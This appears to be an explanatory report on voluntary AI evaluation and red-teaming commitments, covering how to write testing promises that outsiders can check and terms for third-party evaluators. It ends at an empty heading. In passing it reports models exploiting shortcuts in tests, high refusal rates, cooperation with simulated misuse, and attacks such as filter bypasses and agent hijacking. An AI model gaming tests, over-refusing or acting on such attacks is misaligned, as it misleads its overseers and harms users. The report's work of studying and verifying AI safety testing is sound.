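# Voluntary commitments to named AI evaluation and red-teaming plans, and how to verify them

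## What these commitments are and where they came from

A testing commitment is a public promise by an AI developer about who will test a model, when, with what access and resources, and what the company will publish afterwards. Frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose models, have made broadly similar promises since 2023, most of them voluntary. Testers look for severe dangers, such as help with biological weapons or with breaking into computer networks, and for more ordinary faults such as bias. Much of the testing happens before the model is released.

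An outsider can try a model once it is on sale, but cannot see which earlier version the testers had, how many days they had it, or which results the company left out. Brundage, Avin and colleagues (2020) observed in *Toward Trustworthy AI Development* that people outside an organisation are often badly placed to judge whether its conduct matches its stated principles. They compared this with air travel, where passengers trust an aircraft manufacturer because of the technologies, laws and institutions behind it, not because of its publicity about safety. A developer's unsupported claim that it tested a model thoroughly deserves about as much trust as that publicity. The claim deserves more trust if the developer said beforehand what it would do and somebody else can check.

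### Tests and the documents that describe them

An evaluation is a structured test of what a model can do, how it tends to behave, or how well its safeguards work. Anthropic ran several on its Claude 3.7 Sonnet model to gauge biological risk, according to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. They measured how much the model helped novices, how well it automated the work of acquiring a pathogen, and how accurately it answered a public set of biology questions.

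Red-teaming is testing in which people or programs act as adversaries and search for failures. *OpenAI's Approach to External Red Teaming for AI Models and Systems* (Ahmad, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) gives examples from the company's own models. Red-teamers testing GPT-4o's speech features found that the model sometimes answered in an imitation of the user's voice. Others got past the image generator DALL-E's filters against sexual images by using "visual synonyms", descriptions of innocent things that look like the forbidden one, and OpenAI strengthened the filters before release. Human red-teaming is most useful where no reliable benchmark exists yet. Developers can therefore name an evaluation in advance, but not what a red team will find or everything it will try. A promise to red-team commits a developer to very little unless it covers the people, time and access involved.

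Testing is internal when company staff do it and external when outsiders do. A third-party evaluator is an outside organisation that tests a developer's models or reviews its safety work. Ahmad and colleagues argue that outsiders bring expertise the company lacks and reduce real or perceived conflicts of interest. In the campaigns they describe, however, the outside experts are not fully independent, because OpenAI chooses them, decides which version of the model they get, and supplies the instructions and the interface. A tester who receives an early version without safeguards can learn about the model's raw abilities, but not how safe the finished product will be.

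A system card is the report that a developer publishes with a model, describing its tests and safeguards. OpenAI's cards for GPT-4, GPT-4o and o1, for example, include details of the red-teaming. A frontier safety policy is a published document that sets out how a developer will test for severe risks and respond to the results. Under Microsoft's policy, as METR quotes it, the company runs initial checks during pre-training, when pre-training ends and before deployment, and examines more deeply any model that shows frontier capabilities. A full testing commitment covers one particular model and comes before the tests, whereas a system card appears after the tests and a policy covers models in general.

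### Three questions to keep apart

What did the developer promise? Did it do what it promised? Was what it did enough? Disputes about testing often run these together.

At the Bletchley summit on AI safety in 2023, four major developers agreed to open their systems to testing before release. According to Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments*, Politico reported in late April 2024 that three of them had yet to give the UK's AI Safety Institute the agreed access. Whether the delay was a breach depends on whether the companies had agreed to give access to every model or only to the next major one, and by what date. Even if all four had opened their systems immediately, the institute might still have lacked the time or skill to find anything.

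Adherence means that the developer did what the commitment says. A company can keep a promise of three days' testing by one small group even if the testing is poor, and it can break a promise by replacing the evaluator it named with a better one. Anthropic made the same distinction in version 2.2 of its frontier safety policy, the Responsible Scaling Policy. It promised to commission a third-party review roughly once a year, limited to "procedural compliance, not substantive outcomes". Adherence is easier to establish than sufficiency because dates, contracts and logs can provide much of the evidence, while judging sufficiency depends on a science of evaluation that is still unsettled.

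### Why the promise should come first

Brundage and colleagues define a verifiable claim as a falsifiable statement whose likelihood of being true people can assess with evidence and arguments. One of their sample claims is a promise to evaluate the risks of publishing a system together with appropriately qualified third parties, which an auditor could partly check. Another is a promise to act in line with society's interests, which gives an auditor almost nothing specific to check. They regard vagueness as perhaps the most critical obstacle to checking what developers say, and they warn that competitors have more reason to cut corners when nobody can verify claims. They also concede that not every important claim can be verified.

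Even a precise, true claim can mislead if it is made after the tests. Suppose a developer could run ten tests on a model, each with an independent one-in-five chance of a worrying result. If the developer names five of the tests beforehand, the chance that all five come out clean is about 33%. If it runs all ten and then picks five to write up, the chance that it can find five clean ones is over 99%. Every published result is genuine in both cases. Developers can select evaluators and checkpoints (saved versions of a model during training) in the same way. They have a motive to do so, since organisations have by default an incentive to report mainly good news, as Brundage and colleagues note in their discussion of incidents. A promise made before the results are known removes much of this freedom to select, or at least makes its use visible.

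Belfield (2025), in *What information should be shared with whom “before and during training”?*, applies the idea of advance disclosure to testing teams. Before a large training run begins, he proposes, a company could state:

- which internal groups will carry out evaluations and red-teaming, and which external bodies it has contracted;
- what resources and support they will have;
- how many weeks or months they will have.

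Readers can compare the statement with what happens at the evaluation stage and again at release. Belfield also expects practical benefits. Evaluators who know the date can keep staff free, and a company that promises an expensive test, such as a trial measuring how much the model helps people with a dangerous task, sets a standard for its competitors to match.

Belfield expects the burden to be small, because a company that plans its testing already has the information. He also thinks commercial secrecy is unlikely to be an obstacle, since developers later publish the same facts in system cards. This slightly understates the problem. Belfield accepts that training dates can be sensitive because rivals can infer release dates from them, and a published testing period helps rivals make the same inference. A developer could reduce the problem by stating the length of the testing period without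 its start date.

Belfield grants that training can produce abilities nobody predicted, so a list of tests fixed at the outset may lack the one that turns out to matter. That is a reason to treat the list as a minimum and explain additions, but a weak reason to have no list. A more awkward problem is that developers can avoid breaking commitments by promising little. Belfield hopes that vague companies will look bad beside precise ones, which requires somebody to compare them.

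### From red-teaming to third-party evaluators

On 21 July 2023 the Biden administration announced voluntary commitments from seven companies. Ee and O'Brien's *Putting New AI Lab Commitments in Context* lists them as Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Anthropic and Inflection. A second version, the White House's *Voluntary AI Commitments*, followed in September. In it, companies commit to "internal and external red-teaming of models or systems" in areas that include misuse, societal risks and national security. They agree to use "independent domain experts" and to consider, where relevant, weapons, cyber capabilities, tool use, self-replication and bias. They also promise to publish reports that include adversarial testing results. The text does not specify the number of experts, a minimum time, or who selects the experts.

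The scope clause narrows the promise further. Where the commitments mention particular models, they apply only to generative models more powerful overall than "the current most advanced model produced by the company making the commitment". This usually excludes smaller and cheaper models. Read literally, it also excludes any release weaker than a model the company has built but not released, because the word is "produced" and not "released". The July wording, in the White House's *Ensuring Safe Secure and Trustworthy AI* (2023), was narrower still. It covered only models more powerful than "the current industry frontier", so a company that trailed its rivals could release its best model yet without triggering the red-teaming promise. A year later, an independent researcher complained in Transformer's *AI companies are falling short on their promises to the White House* that promises this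 loose are easy to keep technically.

In October 2023 the UK government published *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety*, a set of practices for developers' safety policies. It includes evaluations and red-teaming, as well as a practice the July commitments lacked, in which developers specify risk thresholds in advance, commit to particular safeguards at each one, and prepare to pause if the safeguards are not ready.

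Sixteen companies adopted much of this in the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which the UK and South Korean governments announced at the Seoul summit in May 2024. The signatories affirmed internal and external red-teaming "for severe and novel threats". The full text, available as AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), now uses the term third-party evaluators. Risk assessments should consider results from them, and from home governments, "as appropriate". Companies undertake to assign "sufficient resources" to meeting the commitments, but the text gives no figure. They also agree to explain "how, if at all" outsiders are involved in assessing a model's risks, judging whether the company's safety framework is adequate, and checking whether the company adheres to it. This is close to the distinction drawn above between adherence and sufficiency. But because of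 the words "if at all", a company with no outside evaluators can meet this commitment by saying that it has none.

The scope is wider than in the White House text because it includes models that only match the most advanced ones. Signatories also promised to assess risks before and during training "as appropriate", and to be open about how they do it. Belfield based his proposal on those two promises.

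Each signatory was to publish a safety framework by the next summit, held in France in February 2025. Anthropic had issued the first such policy in September 2023, after METR introduced the idea. By December 2025 there were twenty signatories, and METR counted twelve with a published policy. METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists six Seoul signatories that had published no framework: 01.AI, Inflection AI, Minimax, Mistral AI, Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu AI. All except 01.AI and Minimax were among the original sixteen signatories. IBM, also one of the sixteen, only summarised its existing governance practices.

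Most of the twelve policies are more definite about when to test than about who does the testing. METR found that nine of them address the timing of evaluations. Naver, for instance, aims to evaluate its systems every quarter, and sooner if performance has increased sixfold. In the accountability passages that METR quotes, about half of the policies mention outside involvement, usually with a condition attached.

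| Policy | Part for outsiders | Condition or frequency |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Third parties evaluate capabilities and stress-test safeguards | If OpenAI decides the deployment warrants it and testers are available |
| Anthropic (version 2.2) | Experts advise on assessments; a third party reviews procedural compliance | Review about once a year |
| Meta | External experts join the risk assessment | "Where appropriate" |
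| Magic | External advisers help the engineering team with evaluations | "Potentially" |
| G42 | An external review covers the framework itself | Once a year |
| Cohere | Customers run tests of their own | If they wish, before launching a product |

Although the texts moved from referring to experts in general to referring to third-party evaluators, none of these passages names an outside evaluator or specifies a number of testing days or a budget. Most don't name an internal team either, though Magic assigns the work to its engineering team. An example framework from METR (2025) has separate headings for qualified evaluation teams and adequate evaluation resources, the two items that company policies most often leave unspecified.

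The policies also change. METR's *Published company policies* lists nine versions of Anthropic's policy, from 1.0 in September 2023 to 3.4, so anyone checking adherence first has to establish which version was in force during the tests.

California's Senate Bill 53 has made part of this compulsory. Large frontier developers must publish a framework, comply with it, and report how far third-party evaluators were involved in assessing a new model. The report is due by the time of deployment, which is normally after the tests, so a developer can comply without naming any evaluator in advance. In September 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI went beyond the earlier texts by pledging to admit embedded evaluators, whose staff work inside the developer with access to internal systems.

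## Writing a testing commitment that can be checked

California's law and most of the company policies described above leave the details of testing open. A commitment that outsiders can check has to settle eight matters before testing starts:

1. which models it covers, and what event triggers the testing;
2. which risks the testers will look for;
3. which internal team will test, and whom that team answers to;
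4. which outside organisations will test, by name or by a rule for choosing them;
5. how many working days, how many staff and how much computing power each team will have;
6. which checkpoint the teams will test, and with what access;
7. what the developer and the evaluators will publish, and when;
8. who may change the plan, and how the developer will announce a change.

Strict wording makes a breach easy to see. Companies can also have good reasons for looser wording, since a named evaluator may withdraw, a new risk may turn up during testing, and a detailed account of access may help an attacker. But a phrase such as "where appropriate" lets the company make an exception without telling anyone.

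OpenAI has written a better exception, though it covers safeguards rather than testing. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the company's frontier safety policy, allows it to lower its safeguards if a rival releases a similarly dangerous model without comparable protection. OpenAI must first rigorously confirm the facts and judge that the overall risk does not meaningfully rise. It must also stay more protective than the rival and acknowledge the change publicly, so outsiders will know about the decision even if they disagree with it. Similar conditions would considerably improve most of the loose clauses below.

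### Models, triggers and risks

The best trigger for testing is an event that outsiders can see, such as the first release of a new model. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) uses this trigger for new frontier models, which the company assesses before their first external deployment. For later versions, the trigger is the company's judgement. The company reassesses a version only if it has meaningful new capabilities or material performance gains that the company believes could undermine its earlier reasons for accepting the risk. It may also skip the assessment for low-risk releases, such as one to a few trusted testers.

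Under version 3.4 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), Anthropic publishes a Risk Report, an assessment of the dangers from all its deployed models, every three to six months rather than with each release. It adds a separate analysis when it releases a model it considers significantly more capable than those it has already analysed. This schedule is easy to check, but a model that falls just short of "significantly more capable" can be on sale for months before a Risk Report covers it. Release is therefore the better trigger for a promise about one particular model.

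Testing at release is still too late for some risks, because employees may use a model for months before customers do. OpenAI's framework therefore covers some agents (systems that carry out tasks on their own) that it deploys only internally. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes three stages (research, internal deployment and external deployment), with a safety review before a model advances. Those reviews could serve as triggers for testing if OpenAI published their dates.

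Frequent updates are the main argument for a looser trigger. OpenAI says it now releases better models more often, so it needs tests it can repeat quickly. A full outside testing campaign for every small update would also overload the few organisations able to run one. To address this, a developer can exempt updates that add no new tools and stay below a stated benchmark score, and publish a list of them.

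A fixed list of risks stops a developer from quietly dropping one after a bad result. Without a list, "severe risks" can mean different things at different companies. Google DeepMind includes harmful manipulation, whereas OpenAI moved persuasion out of its framework in April 2025. Anthropic says in its policy that it cannot yet give "highly specific advance detail" on the evaluations that will decide whether a model has crossed a risk threshold. That is a fair reason to leave individual tests unspecified, but not the risks they cover. Anthropic does name the risks it is worried about.

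### Who does the testing

The useful facts about an internal team are its size, its place in the company and its power to delay a release. Ahmad and colleagues at OpenAI note that internal teams suit early work and cases where legal or commercial secrecy keeps outsiders away. Outsiders also see least in these cases. A developer need not publish employees' names, which could expose them to harassment or hackers. It can say, for example, that twelve people will do the testing and that their manager is not responsible for the launch date.

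None of the three companies gives that much detail in its testing clauses. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, made up of company leaders, reviews the results and makes recommendations, which senior leadership can reject. At Anthropic, the chief executive and a Responsible Scaling Officer make the final decision on a Risk Report. Google DeepMind refers to "the appropriate governance function". The Substack analysis *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* calls the governance section "thin" and criticises the framework's reliance on internal judgement.

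A developer can also promise a result from its internal team. In February 2026 Anthropic promised that by 1 January 2027 it would build an internal method for finding jailbreaks, which are inputs that get past a model's safeguards. The method had to match the combined findings of everyone in its bug bounty, a programme that pays outsiders for finding such flaws. According to Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*, the company finished on 6 October 2026, after comparing the method with bounties it had run between April and September. Unlike most such promises, this one had a deadline and a standard to measure the result against. But Anthropic judged for itself whether it had met that standard, and its policy describes such goals as "not hard commitments".

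The strictest way to word a commitment to outside testing is to name the tester. Anyone can then ask that organisation whether it took part, and the developer cannot shop around for a more lenient one. However, the named organisation may lack staff when the model is ready or may refuse the terms on offer. A rule for selecting testers still applies if one withdraws, but it gives the developer more choice, and some rules are easier to check than others. Anthropic's rule for reviewers of its Risk Reports bars organisations with a financial interest in the company, which an outsider could investigate. It also calls for incentives that make candour likely, which is much harder to establish.

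A developer can use both forms, with the rule in its standing policy and the names in a statement about each model. Anthropic has moved some way in this direction with *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), which names METR, the biosecurity nonprofit SecureBio and the consultancy Accenture. The statement would still need to link each evaluator to a particular model and task, and specify what happens if one drops out.

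### Days, staff and computing power

A testing commitment should state the number of working days and full-time staff, and start the count when the testers have working access. A promise of "sufficient time" is impossible to check, and even a number of days can be ambiguous. OpenAI's *o3 and o4-mini System Card* (April 2025) reported that METR's work on the two models had "spanned 15 days". That could mean fifteen working days or about two weeks including two weekends, and the card does not give the number of people. Over 15 days, five evaluators would put in 60 more person-days than one. It is reasonable to ask for headcounts. Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* gives the number of METR staff inside Anthropic as six.

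A fixed period can be too short for careful testing, and Anthropic (2026) gives an example in the published history of its policy. Its first policy required evaluations every three months. In October 2024 the company disclosed that it had finished one round three days late. It said the delay had let its teams improve their elicitation, which means getting a model to show its full ability in a test. It then extended the interval to six months to avoid rushed work, and concluded that its policies needed more flexibility.

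The episode supports both sides. A strict deadline can make testing worse if staff rush to meet it. But the public learned of a three-day slip only because the policy contained a number, and a promise to test "regularly" would have set no deadline to check. A minimum testing period avoids much of the problem, since a team can take longer without breaking the commitment.

Evaluators need enough computing power because they often run the same task many times, and each run costs money. A team with plenty of days but a small computing budget may spend most of that time rationing its runs. A cap on requests per hour can have the same effect, so a commitment that promises a computing budget also needs to promise a minimum request rate.

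### The 20% pledge

In July 2023, OpenAI said it would devote 20% of the computing power it had secured to date, over four years, to research on aligning AI systems much smarter than people. A new group, the Superalignment team, would do the work. This was OpenAI's best-known promise of computing power. Although it is no longer current and concerned research rather than testing, it shows how a number that looks precise can still confuse readers.

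The 20% applied only to the computing power OpenAI had secured by July 2023. OpenAI did not publish that amount or say how it was counted. Suppose, with invented figures, that it had secured 10,000 chips under two-year contracts. A fifth of the chips for the whole four years would give the team 8,000 chip-years, while a fifth of the contracted computing time would give it 4,000. If the company's stock later grew to 100,000 chips, the 2,000 chips promised under the first interpretation would be only 2% of the total.

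The pledge also left the schedule open, so OpenAI could have used little of the promised computing power in the first year and made up the difference by 2027. It dissolved the team in May 2024, about ten months after the announcement, which was too early to judge a four-year total from usage alone. That month Fortune, citing unnamed people familiar with the team, reported that OpenAI had repeatedly turned down its requests for processors and that the team's allocation had never come near 20%. Jan Leike, who had led the team with Ilya Sutskever, wrote publicly as he left that it had sometimes struggled for computing power. These accounts give good reason to doubt that OpenAI was on course to keep the pledge, but they cannot settle the question, because outsiders knew neither the amount the 20% was measured against nor how much had been used.

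A testing commitment can avoid these problems by promising an absolute amount, at a stated price, by a stated date. Readers can also confuse one percentage with another. Constantin (August 2026) reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that OpenAI's new monitoring added about 20% in computing overhead, a figure unrelated to the old pledge.

### Checkpoint and access

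The version that matters most to the public is the release candidate, meaning the checkpoint the developer intends to release and its safeguards. Testing early versions without safeguards can produce results in time to influence later training, but Ahmad and colleagues warn that such versions can be awkward to use, may not show a model's full abilities, and often need separate technical support. Findings from early versions can also be out of date by the time the model is finished.

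The o3 card shows why a testing commitment needs to specify the checkpoint. OpenAI wrote that outside assessors received both early checkpoints and the final launch candidates, but its account of METR's work mentions only "earlier checkpoints". The two statements are compatible if METR had the final version but did not evaluate it, or if only some assessors received both versions. A commitment that assigned a version to each organisation would have removed the doubt.

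A commitment should also describe testers' access carefully, because a tester who can only type into a chat window cannot run thousands of automated attempts. For its own evaluations, OpenAI aims to use the most capable settings, the best available supporting software, and a version of the model that hardly ever refuses dangerous requests. Its clause on third-party evaluation does not extend those terms to outside testers. Security is a good reason to withhold the technical details of access from the public, but a weaker reason to withhold the general type of access, such as whether testers can switch off safeguards.

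### Publication and changes

Publication promises should specify the order of events as well as the content, because a review that arrives after a decision can still inform the public but can't influence the decision. When Anthropic commissions a full external review of a Risk Report, it sends the report to the reviewer within a week of giving it to its board, and asks the reviewer to comment publicly within 30 days. The comments could thus appear up to 37 days after the board received the report. Anthropic says it will try to move towards finishing the review first.

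Promising to publish everything would be reckless if a report explains how to make a weapon. Anthropic's policy is a workable compromise. The company discloses that each redaction exists and tries to give a brief reason. OpenAI allows itself to redact or summarise "where necessary" and does not promise to mark where it has done so.

Plans will change, and changes made after early results come in deserve the most suspicion. Anthropic requires its board to approve changes to its policy in consultation with the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that elects some of its directors. The company must publish the new text by the day it takes effect, which leaves a record but may give no advance notice. Anthropic also publishes a marked-up comparison with the previous version for most of its recent revisions, though its list shows none for version 3.0, the comprehensive rewrite. A plan for a single model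 needs a faster rule that requires a dated notice, the old and new wording, and a reason for the change, all before release.

### The testing clauses compared

The table covers the three companies' policies and the 2023 White House commitments, a joint list included as an example of weaker wording. Bold type marks escape phrases, which let a company decide later whether or how far a promise applies.

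OpenAI's column uses version 2 of its Preparedness Framework, from April 2025. In May 2026 OpenAI (2026) published a separate document on its legal duties and called the framework "the foundation" of its approach to the most serious risks. The company said in August that it was rewriting the framework, but on 1 September its *Path to Astra* still applied the framework to a new model and linked to the April 2025 update.

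| Field | OpenAI, version 2 | Anthropic, version 3.4 | Google DeepMind, version 3.1 | White House list, 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Models and trigger | Deployments with a "**plausible chance**" of crossing a threshold that existing safeguards do not address | Report every 3–6 months; extra analysis for a "**significantly more capable**" model | Before first external deployment; later versions after a "**substantial modification**" | "All **major** public releases" within scope |
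| Risks | Biological and chemical; cyber; AI self-improvement | Chemical and biological weapons; misaligned systems; automated research | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear; cyber; manipulation; automated research and misalignment | Weapons, cyber, tool use, self-replication and bias, "**where relevant**" |
| Internal testers | "Our team"; an advisory group reviews results | "Internal subject matter experts" | No team named; "**appropriate** governance function" decides | "Internal" red-teaming, no team named |
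| Outside testers | "**If we deem**" it warranted, and "**when available and feasible**" | External evaluations "**as appropriate**" | "**Where appropriate**, we **may** engage relevant external actors" | "Independent domain experts" |
| Days, staff, computing | No amounts | No amounts; an officer oversees "**sufficient** resources" | No amounts; "**appropriate**" computing for tests | No amounts |
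| Checkpoint and access | "An **appropriate** checkpoint" during development, if forecasts justify it | No checkpoint fixed; full reviewers see a nearly unredacted report | "Various checkpoints", "**as appropriate**" | Not specified |
| Publication | Scope and results for "**major** deployments", redacted "**where necessary**" | Public Risk Report, with each redaction disclosed | "**Aim** to share" with authorities if a serious unmitigated risk remains | Reports on "new **significant**" releases |
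| Changes | Change log | Board approves; new text public by its effective date | Review at least yearly by "**appropriate**" corporate bodies | No procedure; lasts until similar regulation |

Outside testing is the weakest commitment in the table. OpenAI's framework requires a set of largely automated tests before every covered release. Human red-teaming and third-party evaluation are part of its "deep dives", which the Safety Advisory Group may request.

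Anthropic has detailed rules for outside reviewers, but it is required to use such reviewers only in narrow circumstances. A full review is required when a Risk Report covers a model that meets Anthropic's own definition of being able to automate AI research, and the public version of the report omits information important for judging the risk. The Long-Term Benefit Trust can also request a full review. Reviewing the company's report is different from testing the model.

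A company can do more outside testing than these clauses require. For o3 and o4-mini, the first release under version 2 of its framework, OpenAI gave access to METR, Apollo Research (which tests models for deception), the security firm Pattern Labs, and the American and British government institutes. But OpenAI could have used none of them without breaching its framework, and the same is true for its next release. The LessWrong post *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* makes a similar criticism of the safeguards sections, which it says give no level of assurance, "so the PF isn't much of a commitment".

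### A vague promise rewritten

Consider the promise "external experts will red-team the model before release". Two acquaintances of the chief executive could keep it in an afternoon. Here is a stricter version for an invented model, Larch-2, with invented evaluators and figures:

1. This plan covers Larch-2 and any later version with new tools. Testing starts when we deliver the release candidate, at least six weeks before release.
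2. Testers will examine help with biological and chemical weapons, help with cyberattacks, and resistance to human control. They may add risks; nobody may remove one.
3. Twelve internal testers will work full time for six weeks. They report to the head of safety, who is not responsible for the launch date.
4. The Fenwick Institute will test for help with weapons and resistance to human control. Quayside Security will test for help with cyberattacks.
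5. Each organisation will have 20 working days, at least three full-time staff, and $200,000 of computing credit at our public prices.
6. Both will test the release candidate through automated access, with safeguards on and off. If we change the model or its safeguards, both will have five more working days on the new version.
7. Each organisation will then have ten working days to write. We will publish both reports on release day, removing only details that would help an attacker, and we will mark every removal.
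8. Only the board's safety committee may change this plan. We will publish the old wording, the new wording and the reason within three working days, and always before release. The same rule applies if an evaluator withdraws, and we will name a replacement or state that we have none.

The internal team would contribute 360 person-days and the outsiders at least 120. The 20 days of testing and ten days of writing take up all six weeks, so any retesting would delay the release. For most companies, that delay would probably hurt more than the $400,000 in credit, and it is the part of the plan most likely to meet internal resistance.

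Whether $200,000 in credit is generous depends on how much the tests cost. If one attempt at a cyber task costs $40, the credit buys 5,000 attempts, enough to run 100 tasks ten times each under five different set-ups. At $400 an attempt, it buys 500, half of what a single set-up needs. The developer should ask each evaluator for a cost estimate before publishing the figure.

Under Clause 7, a late report would force the company either to postpone the release or to break its promise, so a slow evaluator could hold up a product. The company could add to the clause that if a report is more than ten working days late, it may release the model with a public notice that the report is missing. It would then have to show that it had delivered the access and computing credit on time. Otherwise, it could benefit from a delay it had caused.

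## Choosing outside evaluators and agreeing their terms

A testing commitment should name each evaluator and disclose the main terms of its contract, because knowing who tested a model is of little use without knowing what they had to agree to first. Suppose two equally skilled teams test the same model for the same number of days, but only one can publish without the developer's written approval. If the other team publishes nothing, it may have found nothing, or the developer may have blocked a serious finding.

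### Kinds of outside tester

A developer can hire individual specialists to answer a narrow question. For ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5, OpenAI asked a panel of experts to try their own biological scenarios on a version of the model that answers even harmful requests (*Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing*, 2025). The experts scored how much its guidance would help someone like themselves compared with a novice. People with laboratory experience may notice that a confident answer would fail in practice, which a written test can miss. But the experts filled in OpenAI's surveys, and OpenAI decided what their answers meant for the release, so a panel like this improves the company's own assessment rather than providing an independent one.

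Specialist evaluators such as METR, Apollo Research, SecureBio and the research nonprofit Transluce design their own tests and often publish their own reports. Their judgement can change a result considerably. METR first estimated that GPT-5.4 could complete tasks that take a person about 13 hours, but cut the estimate to about 6 hours after human reviewers found that some successes came from exploiting shortcuts in the tests (OpenAI, *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations*, 2026). Specialists can also keep their tests from developers. SecureBio keeps one set of tasks entirely private and reports only summary scores, so a company can't train its model to do well on particular questions.

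The main problem with specialists is that there are few of them. Andrew Freedman estimated in NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) that the field consists of a few dozen organisations worldwide. Freedman runs Fathom, a nonprofit that campaigns for independent checks on AI companies.

Government institutes can draw on national security expertise that most private evaluators lack. The UK has the AI Security Institute, formerly the AI Safety Institute, and the US has the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). In August 2024, CAISI, then called the US AI Safety Institute, signed agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic for access to major new models before and after release. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes the company's agreements with both institutes as voluntary.

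Under these arrangements, CAISI discovered two previously unknown security flaws in 2025 in ChatGPT Agent, a product that operates a computer for its user. CAISI at first thought that nobody could exploit them, but it then combined them with a method of hijacking the agent, and the attack worked about half the time. A skilled attacker could have controlled the computer systems the agent could access and impersonated the user on other websites. CAISI had early access to the product but did its red-teaming on the released version. A promise to give a government institute early access is therefore weaker than a promise that the institute will finish testing before release.

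A rival developer has the skills and computing power that other outside evaluators often lack. In August 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic published the results of running their own internal safety tests on each other's models, with some safeguards relaxed. Anthropic found GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 too willing to cooperate with simulated misuse. OpenAI found that Claude models refused up to 70% of the questions in some tests of factual accuracy. All the models were already on sale, and few companies would show a competitor an unreleased one. Rivals also have a reason to exaggerate each other's faults, or to understate them if they expect the same in return.

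Independent researchers can test a released product without negotiating a contract, but they risk breaking the company's terms of service. Those terms may forbid the prompts a safety researcher needs to try, and the company can close the researcher's account or threaten to sue. In March 2024 a group led by Shayne Longpre proposed that developers offer a safe harbour, meaning a promise to protect good-faith research. Companies would agree not to take legal action against researchers who followed rules for disclosing flaws, and would give them a fair way to appeal the loss of an account. Developers would still have to distinguish researchers from attackers posing as researchers, so there is good reason to have someone independent review disputed cases. A safe harbour requires little from a company and is easy to check because the promise is public. It doesn't give researchers access to unreleased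 models, so it can add to a pre-release testing plan but cannot replace one.

### The evaluators' terms and OpenAI's

Evaluators have begun to write their own standard terms. The AI Evaluator Forum, a group of organisations that test AI systems, produced AEF-1, a set of minimum operating conditions for third-party evaluations. It covers access, conflicts of interest, control of the analysis, openness about methods, and sensitive information. It also includes a checklist that evaluators can fill in and publish with their results. METR, Transluce and SecureBio have all used the standard.

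On 18 September 2026 the forum published an open letter on embedded evaluators. More than 100 people signed the AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), including the computer scientists Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell. Its five conditions are:

1. evaluators who are independent of the company;
2. several evaluation organisations with different expertise, free to report their disagreements;
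3. openness about methods, findings, access and terms;
4. protection from retaliation;
5. access equivalent to that of highly privileged employees.

Some of the signatories run or work for evaluation organisations, which stand to gain from these conditions.

Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposes that evaluators try to verify or falsify a company's safety claims and report publicly. The company and the evaluator can then use those claims to settle how much access is enough. For example, if a company claims that no model has tried to escape its control during internal use, the evaluator needs the records of that use. Apollo calls the proposal a minimal starting point and limits it to the risk that models secretly work against their developers.

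The table compares the letter with OpenAI's general policy of November 2025, including the contract excerpts that OpenAI published with it.

| Term | AI Evaluator Forum letter | OpenAI, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Payment | Never depends on findings; no other significant business with the company | Offered to all assessors; never depends on results |
| Approval of evaluators' staff | Not covered | Not covered |
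| Depth of access | Same as senior employees who assess comparable risks | Models intended for release by default; deeper access when a test needs it |
| Contact with employees | Candid, direct and one-to-one | Not covered |
| Redaction | Time-limited process, restricted to listed interests such as security and privacy | Review for confidentiality and accuracy |
| Unfavourable findings | Evaluator keeps full editorial control | Publication needs written approval |
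| Contact with the board | Prompt and unfiltered | Not covered |
| Retaliation | Protection against lawsuits and loss of funding | Not covered |

OpenAI's May 2026 playbook fills few of these gaps because it is mostly about how evaluators should run and report tests. It does add that OpenAI shares advice on getting the best performance from its models and gives evaluators records of a model's reasoning when a test needs them.

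### Money and staff

Everyone agrees that an evaluator's payment should not depend on the result. This removes the most direct incentive to please the developer, but the evaluator may still hope for another contract. Tech Policy Press' *A plan to fund independent assessments of general purpose AI* points out that many assessors are small and could easily come to depend on the companies they assess. Refusing fees reduces this problem but does not eliminate it. METR takes no payment from AI companies, but according to NPR it has disclosed that working with unreleased models and using products without paying the full computing cost give it an incentive to stay on good terms with them. The computing credit promised to both evaluators in the Larch-2 plan would be a similar benefit, so their reports should mention it.

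A company can also have other business with its evaluator. Anthropic chose Accenture for an embedded evaluation in September 2026, but Accenture works with another part of Anthropic to promote business use of Anthropic's products. NPR found no mention of the potential conflict in either company's press release. If that business is significant to Accenture, the arrangement fails the first condition in the forum's letter.

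Individual evaluators can also have conflicts of interest. Apollo Research excludes people with a financial interest in a company from any evaluation of it. AEF-1 asks whether staff on an evaluation also work for the developer or a direct competitor. Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, criticises this question for covering only simultaneous employment, which misses someone who left the company last month or has a job offer from it. He cites METR's assessment of Anthropic, in which one evaluator was in talks with Anthropic about a job. The checklist answer was still "No", which was correct because the question doesn't cover job talks. Bak-Coleman learned of the talks from METR's own disclosures, but a reader who relied on the checklist would have missed them.

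Scientific journals have dealt with this problem for years. PNAS, for example, treats competing interests from the previous 48 months as relevant. A similar rule would clearly improve AEF-1. Banning everyone with past ties would go too far, because people with the right expertise have usually had some contact with the companies, as Robin Bloomfield, a founder of the safety consultancy Adelard, told NPR. It would be sensible to require evaluators to disclose past work for the companies and to exclude anyone currently discussing a job with them.

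Developers may also want to approve the evaluator's staff. According to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026), the agreements OpenAI announced in November 2026 let it approve each member of a research team in many cases. A company has good reason to vet people who will see its secrets, but it could also use this power to keep out a known critic without explanation. A contract can limit the veto to security and conflicts of interest, require written reasons, and let the evaluator publish how many people the developer rejected.

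### Access and conversations with employees

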